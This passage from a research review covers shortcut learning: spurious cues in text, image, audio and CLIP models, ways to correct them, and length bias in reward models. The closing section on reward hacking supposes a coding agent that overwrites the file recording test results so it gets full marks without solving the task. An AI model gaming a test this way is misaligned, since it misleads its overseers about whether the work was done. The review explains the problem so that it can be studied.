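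This ranking depends on the correction method. With a product of experts, the full method reached 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the ten single words. For every identity, it made the classifier more accurate on non-toxic comments than the simpler approaches did, but less accurate on toxic ones.

On MNLI, retraining the last layer lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38%. A product of experts worked better there and raised accuracy on HANS, the test set built to defeat the overlap rules, from 52.4% to 63.8%. On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose from about 10% to 54%, but the result ranged from 37% to 75% across three training runs. So even after correctly naming a shortcut, a developer still has to choose a correction.

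The method is cheap: one MNLI run costs about $10 in language-model fees. It also does not depend on one proprietary model. When the open model gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o in the discovery steps, eight of its ten final patterns matched those found with GPT-4o. The main limit is that shortcuts must be expressed as code. The method will not find shortcuts that involve topic or writing style, because these are hard to write as a true-or-false test on the text.

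### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery steps on RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with chosen and rejected responses. Developers use it to evaluate reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. A reward model that learned shortcuts from such preferences would train the language model to use them.

| Part of the dataset | Pattern in the response | Points to | Odds ratio |
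|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | An apology, such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Chosen | 3.6 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |

These are only correlations, because the researchers did not test any reward model on them. They also differ widely in kind. The Harry Potter pattern comes from the topics of particular prompts, while refusing a request for personal information, which had the highest odds ratio (161), may simply be the right response. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical filter. That could mean that the data contain no surface cues or that the tests could not express them.

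### Clustering explanations of images

Nobody can write an image feature such as "the background is a lake" as one line of code. SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, therefore starts by finding what the model uses, and a person then names it.

The first ingredient is a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes it by passing the network's output backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides its share of the output, its relevance, among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

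relevance passed from j to i = (contribution of i to j / all contributions to j) × relevance of j

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 1 and 0.5, they receive 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output.

SpRAy then computes the similarity of each pair of heatmaps, uses the similarities to place the images in a low-dimensional space, and looks for clusters. If the heatmaps in one cluster highlight the horse and those in another highlight a copyright tag in the corner, the network has two ways of recognising horses. A person inspecting the clusters can label every image in the second one "tag". The procedure also works with relevances from deeper layers, where it can separate cues that overlap in the picture, such as an object and a colour cast.

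Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender tested whether such labels are good enough to correct a model in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026). They used five image tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | How opaque an added watermark is |
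| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain a tumour? | Colour cast of the hospital |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, it agrees in 98% of the images of one class and half of the images of the other. Each version has only 800 training images, so a minority group has 8 of them, plus 2 validation images. They left Follicles, a real dataset of about 1,500 images, unchanged.

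SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of these nine versions: both versions of CelebA Blond, asymmetric CelebA Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17. The labels were nearly perfect on Squares, where the shortcut is simple and fills most of the picture. The worst usable labels were on symmetric CelebA Smiling, where only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there.

To get even these results, Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

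In some of its failures, SpRAy may have found shortcuts other than the planted one. In Camelyon17, it grouped together images with a black bar across them, which all happened to belong to one class. In CelebA Blond, it grouped faces by background colour. The experiment counted these groupings as errors because it measured agreement with the planted shortcut, but a developer looking for unknown shortcuts would want to know about a black bar that appears in only one class.

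### True labels against discovered labels

Delzer and Bender then corrected the same trained networks twice, once with the true group labels and once with the labels from SpRAy. They tried group DRO, last-layer retraining, and two methods that use the labels to find the direction in the network's activations along which images with and without the shortcut differ. P-ClArC removes that direction from the activations, while RR-ClArC continues training with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to that direction.

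Each table cell shows the average of the four group accuracies, with true labels on the left and SpRAy labels on the right. The last row averages the five versions.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
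| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |
| Average | 63.7% | 69.6 / 65.7 | 71.0 / 70.2 | 77.6 / 74.3 | 79.1 / 75.8 |

Using the discovered labels lowered scores by 1 to 4 points on average. The average overstates SpRAy's performance because it excludes the four versions where SpRAy produced nothing usable. For last-layer retraining, the loss was about two thirds of the total gain.

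Individual table cells are unreliable. SpRAy labels sometimes did better than the true ones, which label quality cannot explain. This probably happened because settings were chosen by accuracy on validation groups of two images. The more settings a method has, the more likely it is that one image classified correctly by chance will determine which model is selected.

The small groups hurt last-layer retraining in another way. Delzer and Bender took its balanced data from the training set so that every method had the same images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. On Follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network still got some wrong, the method gained 10 points. Its poor results elsewhere are therefore weak evidence of how it performs with held-out data.

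### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

The best scores in this comparison came from a method that uses no group labels. Counterfactual knowledge distillation asks what would change the network's mind about an image, and has a teacher judge whether the change was a good reason:

1. Train a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, on the same biased data.
2. Use it to alter each image slightly until the network predicts the other class.
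3. Show the altered image to the teacher, who decides which class it now belongs to.
4. If the teacher says that the class has not changed, add the altered image to the training data with its original label.
5. Continue training the network on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose that bold watermarks mostly appear on smiling faces. Given an unsmiling face, the diffusion model may make the watermark bolder, which leads the network to predict a smile. The teacher still labels the face as unsmiling, so the image joins the training data as an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a combination that was rare. If the diffusion model had changed the mouth instead, the teacher would have agreed with the network and the method would have discarded the image. Because the method creates minority examples, it can work even when the original data contain none.

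It also combines two of the steps in naming a shortcut. The image is altered in a way that changes the model's prediction, so the alteration shows something the model uses, and a person can identify it by comparing the altered image with the original.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | Best other method, true labels | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
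| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

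These scores are again averages of the group accuracies. The method scored highest in six of the nine versions, although the other methods had perfect group labels.

However, the comparison is uneven because the teacher supplied information from data that the other methods did not use. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, free of the shortcut. A developer who had such a network could use it directly. A real expert would have to make 4,000 judgements, to cover four altered versions of each of the 1,000 training and validation images.

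The one clear failure was on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average accuracy did not improve and worst-group accuracy fell from 42% to 36%. Another difficulty there was that Delzer and Bender could not tell what was wrong with the altered tissue images by looking at them, because that takes a pathologist.

### Naming cues in sound

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used language models to name the shortcuts. They trained classifiers to recognise five sounds. For each sound, they also built a biased dataset that paired it with a second sound, such as laughter with applause. Every clip of the first sound contained the second, and no clips of the other four sounds did.

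One study examined what a classifier relied on by silencing parts of each audio clip in steps of a tenth of a second and recording how the prediction changed. Six audio-language models then described the tenth of the recording that mattered most to the prediction. Another language model searched for descriptions that recurred across 30 clips of the same sound and were specific to it. A description counted if at least three of the six models had produced it.

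The middle columns of the table show how well the biased classifier recognised its target sound, measured as the average of its accuracy on clips with the sound and its accuracy on clips without it.

| Target and accompanying sound | Tested with the accompanying sound | Tested without it | Description found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" (5 of 6 models) |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" (5 of 6) |
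| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None related to clocks |

The drop in accuracy was significant for the first four pairs, so the classifier had learned four of the five possible shortcuts. The method named three of them and described the fourth, the wind, too vaguely to identify without listening. It did not report the fifth, the clock, which the classifier did not use although it was in the data. For classifiers trained on clean data, the method produced none of the shortcut descriptions.

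The descriptions also contained plain mistakes, such as "explosion" for dense applause and "sneezing" for a small dog. "Crowd noise", which came up for applause in the clean dataset, was not a mistake, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related tags. Bolaños and colleagues count this as an unexpected shortcut found by their method. They did not test the classifier on applause without a crowd, so crowd noise remains a candidate shortcut.

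### Locating a suspected shortcut in images

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem. The user supplies a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and the method shows where in the image a model may be picking it up.

One method compares heatmaps from three networks: the one under examination, one trained to predict an attribute, and one trained to predict the label on data balanced for that attribute. It divides each image into a grid, ranks the cells by importance for each network, and subtracts what the balanced network explains. If the examined network and the attribute network still favour the same cells, those cells suggest a shortcut. The method then groups images with similar maps, since a shortcut can appear in different places in different images.

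On chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the attribute was the patient's recorded sex. The shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow and the lower areas outside the lungs, while the task maps concentrated on the lungs. In a vision transformer, reducing the activations in the shortcut regions and strengthening those in the task regions narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 37 points to 24 and raised overall accuracy by 3 points. In a ResNet-50, the same change, guided by the same kind of grouped map, left the gap almost unchanged.

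Masking parts of the image gave clearer evidence for the maps' task regions than for their shortcut regions. On a version of Waterbirds, covering an eighth of the image where the maps located the bird lowered a ResNet's accuracy by 26.5 points. Covering an equal area of the suspected shortcut changed accuracy by about one point and slightly widened the gap between groups, perhaps because the background is visible almost everywhere. Achara and colleagues caution that their maps do not prove what causes a prediction, and they suggest first using other methods to find attributes worth investigating.

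### Judging whether a cue belongs to the task

A cue can be legitimate even if it passes every test of whether it correlates with the label and whether the model uses it. Among the CivilComments patterns in *UNMASK*, derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them, along with any other patterns in the same comment, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. The method classified them as a shortcut and used them to help define the groups for the correction. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so many people would call them a core feature. Religious words passed the same tests, though few people would want a classifier to treat them as a sign of toxicity.

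In that study, two language models supplied the outside information that Lin and colleagues proved the training data cannot contain, and no person labelled any patterns. GPT-4o was prompted to propose only patterns that are not essential to the task, and Qwen3-32B was used to decide whether an edit had preserved the correct label. In counterfactual distillation, the outside information comes from the teacher, and in SpRAy it comes from the person who inspects the clusters.

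Asking whether an edit changes the correct answer is more concrete than asking whether a feature is relevant. This test works well for sentence pairs, since the prediction should stay the same if the correct answer does. It works less well when the input only provides evidence about the answer. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients. Erasing the scanner's traces from an X-ray does not change whether the patient has pneumonia, so an edit test would flag a model that responds to them. But if the model will only be used in that hospital, the scanner may not be a shortcut.

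Conversely, experts can reject a cue that may hold everywhere. Growing follicles tend to be larger than dormant ones, and Delzer and Bender give no reason to think that this varies between laboratories. They treat size as a shortcut because growing follicles are defined by their layers of cells. In their data, 155 of the 931 dormant follicles were large. A classifier that relied on size would classify most follicles correctly but get these wrong, and only someone who knows what the classification is for can judge how much these errors matter.

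## Whether pretraining and scale reduce shortcut reliance

Most of the networks described so far were pretrained. The ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds had usually trained on ImageNet first, and BERT had trained on books and Wikipedia, but they still learned shortcuts from the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. Developers now pretrain on hundreds of millions or billions of examples, and it is less obvious that networks pretrained at this scale still learn shortcuts.

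Varied data weaken many correlations. If grass agrees with the label "cow" 95% of the time in a narrow collection of photographs but 70% of the time across the web, its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.85. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.20, so when the two disagree, grass outweighs the core feature in the first collection but not in the second. A model may also learn core features during pretraining, which would explain why RoBERTa, pretrained on more text than BERT, relied on fewer of the patterns that *UNMASK* tested.

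But some correlations hold across the whole web, so collecting more data does not remove them. Most photographs of polar bears, for example, show them on snow. Developers also often fine-tune a pretrained model by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for one task, which is again ERM on narrow data.

### CLIP and the correlations in its own training data

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained them together on captioned photographs from the web to give each image and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph without further training, CLIP compares its numbers with those of a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and picks the class with the closest match.

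CLIP did far better than ImageNet-trained networks on altered versions of ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that those tests target the correlations in ImageNet rather than those in CLIP's training data. They collected animal photographs from the website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept the classes where one CLIP model's accuracy changed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on the easier backgrounds and 5,926 on the harder ones. The same CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

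The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the error rate on hard backgrounds divided by the error rate on easy ones, calculated from the accuracies.

| Training data | Network | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (CLIP) | ViT-B/32, used to select the photographs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| LAION-2B (CLIP) | ViT-B/32 | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 | 1.9 |
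| LAION-2B (CLIP) | ViT-L/14, larger | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| LAION-2B (CLIP) | ViT-bigG/14, largest | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| DataComp-1B (CLIP) | ViT-L/14 | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet labels | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet labels | ConvNext-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Larger CLIP models lost fewer points. More data helped much less. Training ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which has about a fifth as many pairs, reduced the drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Training it on DataComp-1B, which is smaller than LAION-2B but more strictly filtered, reduced the drop to 9.4 points.

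Whether the larger models rely less on backgrounds depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, which compares accuracy on the hard photographs with the accuracy predicted from the easy ones. But for all 21 CLIP models in their main results, the error rate on the hard photographs is 1.5 to 2.1 times the rate on the easy ones, and this ratio does not fall with size. The larger models make fewer mistakes on both sets, but a hard background still nearly doubles their error rate.

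The comparison with ImageNet networks is biased against CLIP, because a CLIP model's errors determined which photographs went into the test. The ImageNet networks had also been trained on labelled photographs of the same animal classes. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP models share failures that the older tests did not detect, but weak evidence that they rely more on shortcuts than ImageNet networks do.

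The background also affects CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds, even without training on that dataset. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. In a task of telling spiders from crabs, *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found an accuracy of only about 42% on spiders photographed against a beach. It concludes that CLIP has learned both the stable features and the shortcuts, and often uses the shortcuts when nothing steers it away from them.

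Training on captions does not necessarily reduce shortcut reliance, even though a caption names the animal and often leaves out the scenery. Wang and colleagues proved this for linear networks with one core feature and one shortcut. If the shortcut almost always agrees with the label, varies less than the core feature and is large enough, training with CLIP's loss leads to an error rate of at least about half on examples where the shortcut and the label disagree. They also fine-tuned CLIP on images in which each of nine classes had its own background colour 80% of the time. The CLIP loss gave no real advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the colour.

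### How many of CLIP's errors come from the background

Animals in photographs with unusual backgrounds may also be smaller, partly hidden or oddly posed, so a lower score on those photographs does not prove that the background caused the errors. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate these causes. They grouped similar patches of each image, blocked one group at a time, and measured how much the image's match with the predicted class fell. If the most influential patches lay mostly outside the animal, they counted the error as caused by the background.

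Background-driven errors made up only 6.2% of the errors by OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 7.3% of those on the hard ones. The overall error rates were 32.1% and 46.6%, so background-driven errors account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) similarly reports that isolating the animal from its background left the gap almost unchanged for some of the strongest CLIP models.

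The 7% probably underestimates the background's influence. When a jaguar looks almost as much like a cheetah as like a jaguar, a little evidence from the scenery can change the model's prediction, even though most of the evidence comes from the animal. The method would attribute that error to the foreground.

Agarwal and colleagues then built a more controlled test, COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds. Accuracy was on average 24 points lower than on the original photographs, though the editing itself could have caused some of the drop. The drop ranged from almost nothing for a few classes to more than 50 points for others. The share of errors driven by the background rose to 15.6%, and to 33.9% when the researchers also shrank the object. The effect of object size fits the Waterbirds experiments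 of Hermann and colleagues, where enlarging the bird made the background less of a problem.

Model size helped only a little here. With shrunken objects, the background-driven share was 35.5% for ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B and 32.7% for the much larger ViT-bigG. The network divides an image into patches, and the size of these patches mattered more. With the same training data, the share was 50.7% for patches 32 pixels wide and 30.5% for patches 16 pixels wide.

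*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers were, and that larger versions of CLIP did consistently better. But CLIP did much worse on ambiguous words, such as "crane", and on images that contain writing.

### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models answer questions about images in text, usually by passing the output of an image network to a language model. To test them for shortcuts, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for cues:

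1. GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and filters out parts of the object itself.
2. An object detector scores every image for each cue, and the researchers keep the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and as many with the lowest.
3. The model under test answers three versions of the question whether the object is in the image.
4. The researchers compare the share of "yes" answers with and without the cue, and report the cue with the largest gap for each object.

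They applied this both to images that contain the object, where "yes" is right, and to images that do not, where "yes" is a hallucination. The newest model, Qwen3.5-9B, dates from February 2026 and appears only in a later version of the paper. The others date from 2024 or earlier. None of the models is among the largest of its generation. Each cell gives the share of "yes" answers with and without the cue.

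| Model | Object present, COCO | Object absent, COCO | Object absent, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% / 80.1% | 13.5% / 1.8% | 12.1% / 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% / 86.4% | 6.8% / 0.3% | 18.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% / 80.0% | 18.1% / 3.8% | 9.0% / 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6% / 79.6% | 21.8% / 2.7% | 18.4% / 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% / 67.6% | 11.2% / 1.4% | 5.2% / 0.2% |

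The cue made hallucinations between 5 and 26 times as common. The newer of the two Qwen generations has smaller gaps on COCO but larger ones on ImageNet, so it shows no consistent improvement. Hosseini and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these gaps, because the cues differ between models.

Choosing the largest of many gaps exaggerates its size, although the researchers found that the gaps were larger than chance would produce. The recognition results also share CounterAnimal's weakness, since a hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to see for reasons other than the unusual setting. The hallucination results are more convincing because the object is absent, so the errors can't be due to it being small or hidden.

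Instructions did not remove the gap, even when the prompt named the strongest cue. For LLaVA, a prompt to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised recognition without the cue from 85.2% to 91.2%, but also raised hallucinations with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the image first had the opposite effect, lowering hallucinations from 9.5% to 4.0% and recognition without the cue from 91.9% to 82.3%. These two prompts seem mainly to have changed how often the models answered "yes".

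Part of the problem comes from the image network. A linear classifier trained on such a network's features had an average recognition gap of about six points, similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same images. Some of this gap could have come from the classifier's own training, but prompts cannot correct any part that is already in the image features.

### What fine-tuning adds and how to limit it

Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP's robustness falls after fine-tuning on ImageNet. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that effective robustness dropped significantly even when researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of the frozen image network. The features stayed the same, so the new classifier must have weighted them to suit ImageNet's correlations.

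A stricter approach is to limit how the classifier itself can change. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, propose a method called MARLA. It starts from a network trained with ERM and uses a fifth of the training data, held out from that training:

1. Give each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label and γ is a setting.
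2. Find the few directions in the last-layer features along which the weighted examples vary most.
3. Learn a correction to the outputs that depends only on those directions, and leave the rest of the network alone.

With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 70 times as much as one with p = 0.95. ResNet-50 has 2,048 last-layer features, so an unrestricted update for two classes changes 4,096 weights. Restricting the correction to ten directions leaves only 20 free parameters.

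On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% with ERM to 90.1%, while updating the whole classifier reached 82.0%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3%, while updating the whole classifier reached 56.4%. The researchers chose the settings by accuracy on the worst class, without group labels. The balanced validation set again inflates the Waterbirds result, but the method also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, from 57.6% to 82.8%.

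Like Just Train Twice, MARLA relies on the network's likely mistakes, so wrong labels can mislead it. It also cannot supply a feature that the network never learned. Better pretraining might, but the image and text experiments used ResNet-50 and BERT, so they do not show how much MARLA would gain from a larger pretrained model.

### Reward models that learn length instead of quality

Pretrained language models go through another stage of ERM when developers train them on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, usually itself a pretrained language model with a new output, learns to give each response a score r. Its loss on a pair is typically

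loss = ln(1 + e^(−(r of chosen − r of rejected)))

This loss is also cross-entropy, with the difference in scores as the margin. The model can therefore lower it by using any feature that predicts people's choices, whether or not that feature makes a response better.

Length is the best-known example of a shortcut in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also tracks the number of paragraphs, bold markers and exclamation marks, and the word overlap between question and response. This overlap is similar to the cue that McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI. *UNMASK* found cues of this kind in preference data.

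In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models for length bias on school mathematics problems, where length and correctness are easy to separate. For each problem, they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each of five reward models scored each correct version above the wrong answer. If length had no influence, the two rates would be equal.

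An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it when it was long, evidently because the model rewarded length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, instead sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models also gave correct answers lower scores when they began with an expression of uncertainty, which reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

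The researchers corrected the length bias by finding the direction in the model's activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removing it. In the DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy over the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach failed for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

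### Optimising against a biased reward model

A shortcut does more damage in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because developers train a language model to produce whatever scores highest. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the longer one higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. This difference rarely matters when one response is clearly better. But a language model trained on this score can raise it on every response by writing more, and if the reward keeps rising with length, the responses will keep getting longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) cites earlier studies that found such wordiness in trained models.

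The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, with a newer reward model. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They averaged the results over four runs.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of responses | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
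| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers argue that a model under pressure to be brief drops hedges because they take up words and reward models already favour confident answers. Shorter responses may also leave less room to work out an answer, so the greater confidence may not be what reduced accuracy. Either way, the result resembles that of the classifiers in which correcting one shortcut increased reliance on another.

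Tests on existing responses can miss flaws in a correction to a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that had cut the average correlation between reward and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. When they compared responses to the same prompt, as optimisation does, the four newer reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The researchers also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the true quality of every response is known. Because training changes which responses the language model produces, they recommend measuring several features on responses produced after optimisation.

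### Shortcuts and tampering with a test

Researchers often use "reward hacking" both for exploiting a biased reward model and for cheating on a sound test, but the two problems need different fixes. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and the tests check exactly what the user wants. If the agent overwrites the file that records the results, it gets full marks without solving the task. Denying the agent access to the file would help, but more varied training data for the evaluator would not, because the evaluator had not learned a misleading correlation.

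A length-biased reward model overrates long responses, even those written by a person with no thought of the score. The language model gets inflated scores by writing long responses, without interfering with anything.
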